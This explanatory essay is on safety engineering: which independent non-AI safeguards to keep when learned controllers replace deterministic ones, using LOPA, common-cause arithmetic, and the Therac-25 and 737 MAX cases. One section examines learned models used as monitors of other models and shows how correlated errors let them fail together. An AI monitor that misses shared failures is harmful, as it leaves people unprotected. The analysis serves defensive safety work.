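# Which independent non-AI safeguards to keep when machine learning replaces deterministic controls

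## What counts as an independent safeguard, and how does one go unnoticed?

An independent safeguard is a device, rule or check, such as a boiler's relief valve, that can prevent harm even when the main controller of a machine or process has failed, and that does not fail for the same reason. Most such safeguards were developed around deterministic control, in which fixed rules, circuits or mechanisms give the same output for the same input and state. Learned controllers, which base control decisions on a model trained on data, now do some of this work. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists traffic control, self-driving vehicles and avionics among the safety-critical uses of deep learning. Replacing a deterministic controller with a learned one can also remove safeguards, including some that nobody had listed as safeguards.

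Traffic lights show how a safeguard can go unnoticed, even without machine learning. The old signals used incandescent bulbs of 60 to 70 watts, which gave off a lot of waste heat. In *LED Traffic Signals in Snowy Areas*, Morita, Nakayasu and Munezawa (2002) found that in still air at −10 °C, the lens of a bulb signal was at 10 °C, while the lens of an LED signal drawing 12 to 16 watts was at 1 °C. They then blew artificial snow at both in a cold laboratory. The bulb did not keep its lens clear, and in strong wind the bulb signal gathered more snow by weight than the LED signal because of a ledge under the lens. But the snow slid down the warm lens, and they concluded that it would disappear soon after the weather cleared, while snow on the LED signal would stay.

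In *LED Traffic Lights Getting Bogged Down By Snow*, a county traffic engineer in northern Minnesota told CBS News that snow had covered LED signals for 24 to 48 hours, when the old bulbs would have cleared in a few hours at most. *LED Traffic Lights Can't Melt Snow, Ice* (2009) describes a fatal collision in Illinois at a signal obscured by snow and ice, and mentions dozens of other accidents.

This does not make the LED a mistake. Srinivasan, Carter, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Evaluation of Converting Traffic Signals from Incandescent to Light-Emitting Diodes*, compared crashes before and after the change at 282 junctions in Charlotte, North Carolina. Rear-end crashes at four-leg junctions fell by about 17%, and no other crash type changed by a statistically significant amount. Charlotte gets little snow, so the study was unlikely to detect any effect of the missing heat. They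 also note that agencies convert to save energy and maintenance, and do not expect safety to get worse. For any agency in that position, the heat was a hidden safeguard, meaning something that reduces risk although no current document says that it does.

### Demands, and what a safeguard is worth

Engineers call an occasion that calls for a safeguard to act a *demand*. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the safeguard does not work when that occasion comes. With a single safeguard in place, the basic sum is

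frequency of harm = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

If a safeguard faces two demands a year and has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on each, the plant has 0.02 harmful events a year, or one in 50 years. Without the safeguard, every demand leads to harm, so the plant has two harmful events a year even though the main controller hasn't changed.

If safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual failure chances. This no longer holds when there is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two or more safeguards together. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, work through the example of a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare. Two to five times a year, the pressure rises enough that the outlet must open. A sensor, a logic unit and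 a valve (the instrumented part) open it. If they fail, a mechanical element opens by itself at a slightly higher pressure. For both parts to fail no more than once in 10,000 years at two demands a year, the instrumented part may fail no more than once in 200 demands, which implies a failure chance of 1 in 100 for the mechanical part: 2 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Suppose a later project removes the mechanical element because the electronics have always worked. The expected rate rises from one failure in 10,000 years to one in 100 years. There is still about a 90% chance of no failure in the next ten years, so the people who removed the mechanical element will probably think they were right.

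Multiplying the demand rate by the safeguard's chance of failure can overstate how often harm occurs when there is more than one demand a year, which the process industry's standard calls "high demand". This limit matters for the first example. The calculation assumes that regular tests, rather than demands, uncover a dead safeguard. With the illustrative failure rates in the flare case, the instrumented part breaks down unnoticed about once in 28 years, and testing it about every seven months would keep its chance of failure near 1 in 100. At ten demands a year, the calculation would give one harmful event every ten years. But the part is repaired after each accident, so harmful events cannot happen more often than breakdowns. At two demands a year, the result stays below this ceiling and is a usable estimate that errs on the cautious side.

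### Three tests for counting a safeguard

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method for counting safeguards in process plants. The analyst starts from one cause of trouble, lists everything that could stop it from leading to harm, and multiplies the failure probabilities of the layers that qualify. The lists of requirements for qualifying have grown over the years, and *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), now lists seven attributes. Independence, dependability and auditability matter most when deciding which safeguards to keep.

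An independent layer must not depend on whatever went wrong or share parts with another layer the analyst has already counted. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces an example from a draft international standard in which a reactor can overpressure because it loses cooling water or because its steam control loop fails. In the first case, the control loop would ordinarily shut off the steam, so it counts as a layer with a 1 in 10 chance of failure. In the second, the loop can't count as a layer, so the estimated frequency of a fire is ten times higher.

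The same logic applies to a learned controller. When a bad decision by the model is the initiating cause, no check that sits inside the model or relies on its output earns any credit. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), British guidance written after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, uses a strict rule in its simplest form of the method: two layers count as one if they share a sensor, valve or operator. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* adds that a safeguard can qualify against one cause and not another, which people easily miss. For example, a backup pump that runs on mains electricity counts as a layer against a broken pump but not against a power cut.

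Dependability means that people can count on the safeguard to do what its designers intended, with a failure chance that someone can defend. That failure chance has to cover everything the safeguard needs to work. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) report in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that relief valves at several companies failed between 1 time in 1,000 and 1 time in 50. (Bridges and Dowell were among the originators of LOPA.) Many such valves share a pipe with a hand-operated maintenance valve, which workers had left shut 1 to 4% of the time despite a tag showing that it should stay open. The tag and the pipework were often a bigger source of failure than the relief valve itself. An industry committee responded by setting the failure chance of such an arrangement at 1 in 10 until a site could prove that its own was lower.

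A safeguard is auditable if someone can repeatedly check that it still works. The check is a functional test for hardware and a drill for people. Bridges and colleagues report that most companies they deal with have no programme to test how operators respond to critical alarms.

A hidden safeguard fails the audit test because nobody tests a safeguard that isn't listed, but it may still protect people. The three tests determine what an analyst may claim, and they are rightly strict because the usual error in safety analysis is claiming too much. A replacement project carries the opposite risk of overlooking a safeguard, because one that earned no credit in the old analysis is not on the list of things the new system must preserve.

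### Five kinds, and what each one survives

A controller can send a bad command even when none of its parts has failed, respond correctly to a false sensor reading, freeze, or lose power. The first case deserves special attention with learned controllers. The National Academies point out that methods built around component failure need to be supplemented with methods for systems that run as intended but meet a situation they can't handle.

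Physical limits survive all of these. A vessel strong enough for the highest pressure its pumps can produce needs no signal, and Frederickson's table of typical values puts its chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 or lower if the owner keeps up inspections and repairs. The table gives 1 in 100 for a relief valve, which is mechanical but has to move. Physical limits can still be defeated by corrosion or by alterations, such as fitting a larger pump that produces more pressure than the vessel can hold.

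A hardwired interlock blocks an action unless a required condition holds, such as a closed guard before a machine can start. A hardwired trip acts later. According to Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks*, it detects that the process has gone past a set point and brings it back to a safe state. If these devices have their own sensors and relays, they still work after a bad command, a frozen computer or a false reading on the controller's instruments. They can also protect against a loss of power if the engineer arranges for the valve to move to its safe position when the current stops. Much of this protection is lost if they share a sensor or valve with the controller, or if a technician leaves the bypass on. Bridges and colleagues argue that the reliability calculations in the standards ignore the bypass error, so a function with a calculated failure chance below 1 in 1,000 may in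 practice do no better than 1 in 100. Another recurring problem is spurious trips, where the safeguard acts although there is no danger.

A simple software limit might be a few lines of code that block any command above a fixed value. If it stops the action outright, it is a *hard limit*; a warning that a person can dismiss is weaker. A software limit still works when the model issues a bad command, which is valuable for a learned controller and takes little code. But a limit on the same computer freezes along with the controller, and one that reads the same faulty sensor will let a dangerous command through. The Buncefield guidance therefore doesn't let a site claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) for an ordinary control system, even if the site's own records look better. If a layer shares parts with the control system whose failure caused the problem,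 the guidance credits the layer with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten and asks for proof that the two are independent enough.

The value of a human check depends heavily on what the person looks at. An operator who measures a tank's level by hand can catch a false sensor reading, a bad command or a dead computer, but one who reads the level off the controller's own screen cannot catch the false reading. Frederickson's table lists a trained, unstressed person as failing 1 time in 100, an operator responding to an alarm 1 time in 10, and a person under stress anywhere from half the time to always. Adding people from the same shift adds little to the calculated protection, because under LOPA any one work group can count only once per scenario.

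A fallback is the simpler mode of control, automatic or manual, that takes over when someone or something stops the main controller. It covers a freeze, a power loss if it has its own supply, and any other fault that gets detected. It does nothing about a bad command that goes unnoticed, so its protection is limited by whatever triggers it. Switching the process off is not always a safe fallback. According to the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for process plants (IEC, 2003), some processes are in a safe state only while something keeps controlling them. A fallback for such a process has to be able to run it.

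### How a safeguard goes unnoticed

Some safeguards are by-products of old hardware, like the warm lens and the copper telephone line. Government Technology's *The digital landline switchover* explains that the copper line carried enough current to power a corded phone during a power cut, and designers of personal alarms for elderly people relied on this. Digital lines need mains power at the customer's end, so someone now has to specify, pay for and check the protection that the copper line provided automatically. Nearly two million people in the UK use such alarms, according to the UK government's *Vulnerable people using safety alarms to be better protected*. After some incidents, telecoms companies agreed in November 2024 to offer vulnerable customers a visit from an engineer to test the alarm after the switch, and a minister urged the companies to extend battery backup beyond the existing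 one-hour minimum.

Other safeguards sit in code whose purpose people have forgotten. The Buncefield guidance warns that small changes to an ordinary control system may not get the strict change control that a safety system gets, and that operators may set up their own alarms to tell them when a tank is nearly full. Limits and settings can accumulate this way without any record of why they were added. For example, an engineer might find a cap of 80 on a pump that can run at 100. The cap may protect a weak pipe, or it may be left over from a pump scrapped years ago, and the code would look the same either way. Training a model on the plant's records won't settle the question either, because the cap kept the pump from running above 80 and the records don't show what happens when it does.

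Informal human work is even harder to see, because much of it lowers the demand rate without looking like a safeguard. People filling a tank confirm the flow rate, measure the level by hand and notice when an instrument behaves oddly. A site may also habitually run one tank nearly empty, so that a normal delivery could not overfill it. The Buncefield guidance treats such habits as legitimate reasons for a lower risk estimate, but cautions that they can change in the normal course of business without anyone realising that the change matters. The recorded demand rate is already lower because of this work, so an analyst who applies the old rate to a new controller assumes, without writing it down, that the work will continue.

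Other safeguards act so rarely that they look useless. Suppose demands come at random, once in 20 years on average. The chance of seeing none in ten years is about 61%. A safeguard with no purpose would also see none, so ten years without a demand barely help to tell the two apart. It would take about 60 years for the chance of seeing no demands to fall to 5%, and few control systems last that long.

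Even when a safeguard acts, the event may leave no record. Bridges and colleagues count a near miss whenever a problem reaches the last one or two layers of protection, or whenever someone finds a layer that isn't working. They think a healthy industry would report 20 to 100 near misses for every actual loss, and they estimate the current ratio at about 2. Physical limits are even harder to track this way, because a motor too weak to break the machine it drives has no activations to report.

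## Can a second AI model serve as the safeguard?

A team that replaces a controller and its interlocks with a learned model may propose a second model as the new safeguard, to monitor the first and stop it when it goes wrong. A second model usually lowers the risk, but it helps less if both models tend to fail on the same occasions, and the evidence so far suggests that learned models often do.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

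A channel is a complete path from sensor to action. If a system has two channels, either of which can prevent the harm by itself, and each fails independently on 1 demand in 100, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). If the channels share a weakness, the second factor is instead the chance that the second channel fails *given that the first has just failed*, which can be as high as 1.

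The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for this. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both channels, and that the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, then

probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, which is about eleven times as high as 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would only reduce the figure to about 0.0010, while halving β would reduce it to about 0.0006, so it is usually better to make the second channel more different than to add a third.

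### Programs written separately still fail together

N-version programming is an old attempt to achieve independent failures in ordinary software. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently.

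Researchers asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and checked its output against a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the average version failed about 700 times in the million. If the versions had failed independently, two or more should have failed on the same input about 127 times. Instead, this happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once.

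Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand afterwards. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared cosines instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds. Neither mistake came from the specification, and the students hadn't copied each other, since the shared faults turned up at both universities.

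Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's process had been casual, the testing too light and the problem too small for the versions to differ much. In their own experiment, with six versions in six languages, the critics found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't measure independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the critics' 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms, leaving the programmers little room to differ. A NASA team had also found the same dependence between failures in 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own.

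The reply is convincing on independence. Using students is a weakness, but the critics' experiments also used them, and the most experienced programmer in the 1986 study made several of the same mistakes as the others.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the 1986 specification, 23 in each of three programming languages. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) compares the number of inputs, out of a million, on which two or more programs failed:

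| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' programs, but the agents' failures occurred together. Changing the programming language barely changed the number of joint failures. This evidence covers ordinary code written by AI, but not yet models that make the control decisions themselves.

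### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained the pattern in 1985 with a model that Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set out for non-specialists. Give every possible demand a difficulty, defined as the chance that a newly written program will fail on it. Suppose two teams work with no contact at all, so that on any *particular* demand their failures are independent. On a demand picked at random, the chance that both fail is then

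(average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

The first term is what simple multiplication gives. The second is zero only if every demand is equally hard, which is very unlikely in practice. When the first program fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail too.

In Littlewood and colleagues' example, all programs get the same 99% of demands right. On the rest, a program's chance of failure ranges from 10% to 70%. A single program fails on 0.58% of all demands, and a pair fails together on 0.37%. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates would give only 0.003%. The second program removes only about a third of the failures, even though the two teams were as independent as people can be.

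Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each demand has a separate difficulty for each method, and the covariance between the two difficulties replaces the variance. A covariance can be negative, so such a pair can in theory fail together less often than independent channels would. Suppose 1 demand in 100 comes in fog and another 1 in 100 in low sun. One channel fails on half of the fog demands and no others, and the other fails on half of the low-sun demands and no others. Each channel fails on 1 demand in 200, but they never fail together.

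Real pairs of channels are rarely this simple. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify a claim of negative correlation for a real system, because measuring it requires many versions made by each method. They also warn that a very different second channel can still be a bad choice if it is much less reliable than the first.

### Shared errors among learned models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. In their data, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, and 20 models rated 1,800 résumés paired with job descriptions. When two of the 71 models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

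A common design sounds an alarm when two models disagree. At the 60% rate, the alarm would stay silent in most cases where both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture, so replacing both models with better ones may make them less independent.

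Kim and colleagues looked at which wrong answer the models share. For a safeguard, it matters even more whether models are wrong on the same items in the first place. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families that act as judges, a common way to check the output of other models. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation r between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

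effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

By this measure, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if they had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. However, item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

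Vision models show much the same pattern. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, asked 17 models from eight families questions about pictures and found an error correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. The 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten kinds of model on labeling the pixels of an image recorded in many wavelengths. On one run, all ten got the same 1,779 pixels wrong, and nearly all of these belonged to just two classes. These shared errors illustrate the Eckhardt and Lee account. The confusion came from the recorded wavelengths, so an eleventh architecture using the same data would probably fail there too.

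For two channels with the same failure rate, error correlation is nearly equivalent to β. If each fails on 1 demand in 100 and the correlation is 0.39, both fail on about 0.004 of demands. That is 40 times the rate expected if their failures were independent, and only two and a half times better than a single channel. But nobody in these studies tested a monitor on a plant or a vehicle, and Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time. The correlation may well be lower when failures are rare. In Knight and Leveson's counts, an average pair of programs failed together 13 times in a million, which is about 2% of an average program's failures but still far more often than independence predicts.

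People seem to make different mistakes from models, which is a reason to keep a person as one of the channels. On Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. *LAION-C* (2025) compared the mistakes of vision models and people on images unlike those in the models' training data. Agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is an identical pattern of errors.

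### The case for a learned monitor

Some hazards are very hard to put into a simple rule. A light curtain can stop a machine when something crosses a line, but it can't recognise that a worker has collapsed just outside the line, or that the haze near a pump is smoke rather than steam. A learned monitor might recognise these hazards. Even an unreliable monitor is worth having if the only alternative is no protection against them.

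Imperfect diversity still lowers risk. In the beta-factor example, the pair was eleven times worse than an independent pair would be, but nine times better than one channel. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while majority votes of three failed on 0.004%. Some trios did worse than some single programs, so an engineer can't use the average to predict how a particular trio will perform. Littlewood and Rushby (introduced below) note that Airbus flight controls with diverse software had been used very heavily by 2012, apparently with no critical failure where the makers had used diversity.

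Results are mixed on whether a panel of judges outperforms its best member. Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the full panel. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every individual judge, even though the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Bugaud trained a further model to choose between the candidate answers from several models, and this combination beat the best single model by about two percentage points on one benchmark.

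Majority voting is a poor guide to safeguards because several weaker judges that share a mistake can outvote a good one. A safeguard can instead let any one channel stop the action. An extra channel then can't cause a missed demand, but it causes more spurious trips.

The disagreement is more about how much credit a second model should get than about whether it helps. The only safe basis for credit is a test of the pair together, and the number of trials needed soon becomes very large. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure chance below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the far stricter levels that aircraft need.

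### A channel simple enough to be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way around part of this problem. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hardwired and does much less. It is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

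Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. For B, the assessor doesn't estimate how often it fails. The assessor estimates the probability that it is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which its design would fail. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, whatever A does.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A fails.
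3. The system therefore fails, at worst, when A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same on every demand. A's failure suggests that this demand is a hard one, but it tells us nothing about that fact.
5. So the assessor may multiply the two probabilities.

Step 4 doesn't work for two complex channels because the assessor needs the probability that channel B fails on the particular demand, which is higher when the demand is hard.

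The multiplication assumes that the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice a doubt can affect both, for instance if the two design teams misunderstood the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts into a separate term C, which gives an upper bound of roughly

C + (chance that A fails) × (chance that B is imperfect)

The paper gives plausible values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for A and 1 in 100 for B's imperfection. Multiplying the values for A and B gives 0.00001, and adding C gives 0.00002, or 2 failures in 100,000 demands. Making A and B much better would at most halve this, because C would remain. The total excludes random hardware failures, such as a broken relay, so an engineer has to add those.

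Claiming that the channel is perfect requires an exact statement of what it must do, a proof or exhaustive analysis that it does so, and tests without failures. One failure in the final assessment disproves the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel.

They wrote about conventional software and hardware, but a learned controller fits the role of A well if someone can test it on demands that match real operation. A large learned model is a poor candidate for B because it is not simple and its tasks usually have no exact specification to check it against. A pressure switch that cuts the power at a fixed value is a much better candidate.

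Even a perfect B protects only against the hazards its designers wrote down. For example, a flawless pressure trip does nothing about a toxic leak at normal pressure. This limitation is the strongest argument for a learned monitor, but it supports using one alongside the simple channel, not in place of it.

### What to vary

Using different sensors and physical principles probably matters most, because two channels that read the same false signal can fail together however different their software is. Littlewood and Rushby report that nuclear plants commonly base separate protection channels on different quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. They also describe a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which ordinary software with no diverse backup mishandled false spikes in the readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The code that cleans up a sensor's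 signal therefore needs a diverse backup as much as the code that acts on the signal.

Devices that work on different physical principles are also less likely to fail together under harsh operating conditions. Two identical gauges in one hot room, for example, will tend to fail in the same heatwave. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applied the theory of difficult inputs to hardware, with harsh operating conditions taking the place of difficult inputs.

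A separate team should write the second channel's code, working from the hazard rather than from the first channel's specification, which may be wrong. The second channel should also be able to act without depending on the first. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers managed the fuel with ordinary software, and the one the system had selected as healthier could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. The investigators recommended that the device always be able to trigger the warning.

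Using learned models from different suppliers gives limited protection against shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' two sets of exam answers, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so models from different companies still showed most of that agreement. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A buyer should compare the models' errors before paying for two brands.

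Two models trained on one plant's records both lack data about conditions outside the old controller's limits. Data from another site, simulation or deliberate tests can fill part of that gap, but only one of the models should get it, because otherwise both will share any errors in the new data.

None of the software studies covers power supplies or maintenance, but either can make both models fail together. Two models on one server both stop when the power fails, so the safeguard needs its own supply or a design that goes to the safe state when power is lost. A technician who calibrates two different sensors against the same faulty reference instrument makes both wrong. Ideally, two crews with their own instruments would each service one channel. A site with only one crew can at least service the channels on different days and test the first before starting on the second.

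## What happened when software replaced physical interlocks?

So far, the evidence for putting a simple channel beside a complex one has been theory and counts of program failures. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner are real cases in which engineers gave software a job and removed or disabled a device that could have overruled it. Neither system used machine learning. The Therac-25 ran a conventional program written in assembly language, and the function that failed on the 737 MAX followed fixed rules.

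### Two radiotherapy machines with the same software error

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Hospitals in the US and Canada installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

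The hazard arises because one machine delivers two kinds of treatment. For electron treatment, magnets spread out a weak beam before it reaches the patient. For X-ray treatment, a beam about 100 times stronger hits a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evens out. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam comes on with the wrong equipment in place, the patient gets a huge dose.

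On AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, the computer only added convenience to hardware that could work without it. Independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against other unsafe operation. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and chose not to duplicate all of that hardware. Software both moved the turntable and checked its position.

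In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within about 8 seconds. Inside the program, this happened:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program marked data entry as complete. The mark recorded that the cursor had been there, not that it was still there.
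2. One routine read the X-ray entry, loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
3. The routine was supposed to watch for edits during that time. But it watched only while a certain flag was on, and it cleared the flag after the first of several short delays, so it missed any later edit.
4. The operator changed the entry to electrons. A separate routine read the new entry and sent the turntable to the electron position.
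5. The first routine finished, found data entry marked complete and let the treatment go ahead with the X-ray beam settings. Apparently nothing in the software compared those settings with the turntable's position.

The screen showed the corrected entry and a message that the beam was ready. The operator turned on the beam, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54".

The beam was so dense that it saturated the ion chambers, the detectors that measured it. They gave a low reading, and the display showed that only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested had been delivered. This apparent underdose gave her a reason to continue, which she could do by pressing a single key. She pressed it while the patient was getting up from the table to find help. She could neither see nor hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Simulations later indicated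 that the patient, who died five months after the accident, had absorbed 16,500 to 25,000 rads of radiation instead of the 180 his doctors had prescribed.

The machine had detected a fault and stopped, but it classified the fault as a minor pause, which an operator could dismiss by pressing a key, up to five times before a full reset. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After so many stops without any harm, operators had learned to press the key.

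AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and the clinic put the machine back into service. On 11 April the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could trigger the fault at will, and found that it depended on typing speed. His first measurement of the dose, about 804 rads, was far too low because his ion chamber had also saturated.

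At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger heard about the error and looked for it in his Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students started using that machine, its fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. They then went months without tripping. Borger found that certain unusual editing sequences blew the fuses, and he traced the problem to the same software error. On the Therac-20, the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. The students were placing frequent demands on a safeguard, and the staff were replacing its fuses without knowing what it was protecting against.

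### How AECL estimated the risk, and what it added afterwards

In March 1983, AECL's analysts drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. They assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained, so their figures for computer failure apparently covered only hardware. They gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion and "computer selects wrong mode" 4 in a billion, without justifying either figure. If the second figure is per treatment, it implies one such event in 250 million treatments. The Tyler clinic had treated a little over 500 patients when it had two overdoses in three weeks from mishandled changes of mode.

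After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not make the switch fail. It changed the design and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a strange striped burn that winter, hospital staff wrongly ruled out an overdose, partly because of that figure.

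The Canadian radiation regulator, the Hamilton clinic's lawyer and a consultant to the clinic each asked AECL for a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. Four more patients received overdoses before AECL agreed to install one.

The last of these accidents, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different error. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on each pass through a set-up routine, but the counter could hold only values up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command at one of those moments. The beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient with a light, and the patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

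Fixing the typing error would not have fixed this one. However, an AECL manager said that the full set of software and hardware changes planned in response to Tyler, which AECL had not yet installed, would have prevented the accident. That is a good argument for protecting against the harmful event as well as fixing each known bug, because a circuit that stops an excessive beam works whatever the cause.

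AECL's final plan included several such protections. A hardware circuit would shut down the beam after one abnormal pulse, independently of the software. The old software had waited for three high readings, which took 0.3 seconds. Another sensor would show the turntable's exact position, and interlocks would block the beam unless the turntable was in a treatment position and, for X-rays, the target and filter were in place. After any dose-related fault, the operator would have to re-enter the whole treatment.

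An outside consultant also inspected the most safety-critical code. He found no path that would make the beam-spreading and energy-selection functions go wrong, but the code was too complex for him to be confident, so AECL added hardware interlocks for both functions. Edward Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, wrote that his agency could not be certain that all the dangerous software errors were gone, but was confident that the new protections would prevent catastrophic results.

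### The column cutout on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

A 737 pilot raises or lowers the nose with the control column, which moves two hinged panels on the tail called elevators. The elevators are attached to a much larger surface, the horizontal stabiliser. An electric motor tilts the stabiliser to keep the aircraft balanced, or "in trim". If the stabiliser tilts too far, it can overpower the elevators.

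Earlier 737s had a protection against this. When a pilot pulled the column back, a switch interrupted any electrical command to move the stabiliser nose-down. Pilots pull back anyway when their aircraft starts to dive, so this column cutout worked without anyone having to diagnose a fault or decide to use it. That also made it easy to overlook, because pilots experienced it as part of how the aircraft flew.

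The 737 MAX had a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes it as a part of the existing speed trim system that improved handling in pitch. When the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down to make the column harder to pull. It had to act while the pilot was pulling back, which is when the cutout would have blocked it. Boeing therefore changed the switching so that the nose-down cutout had no effect while MCAS was active.

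The designers deliberately disabled the cutout because it conflicted with MCAS. Their mistake was to do so without adding an equally dependable limit on what MCAS could do.

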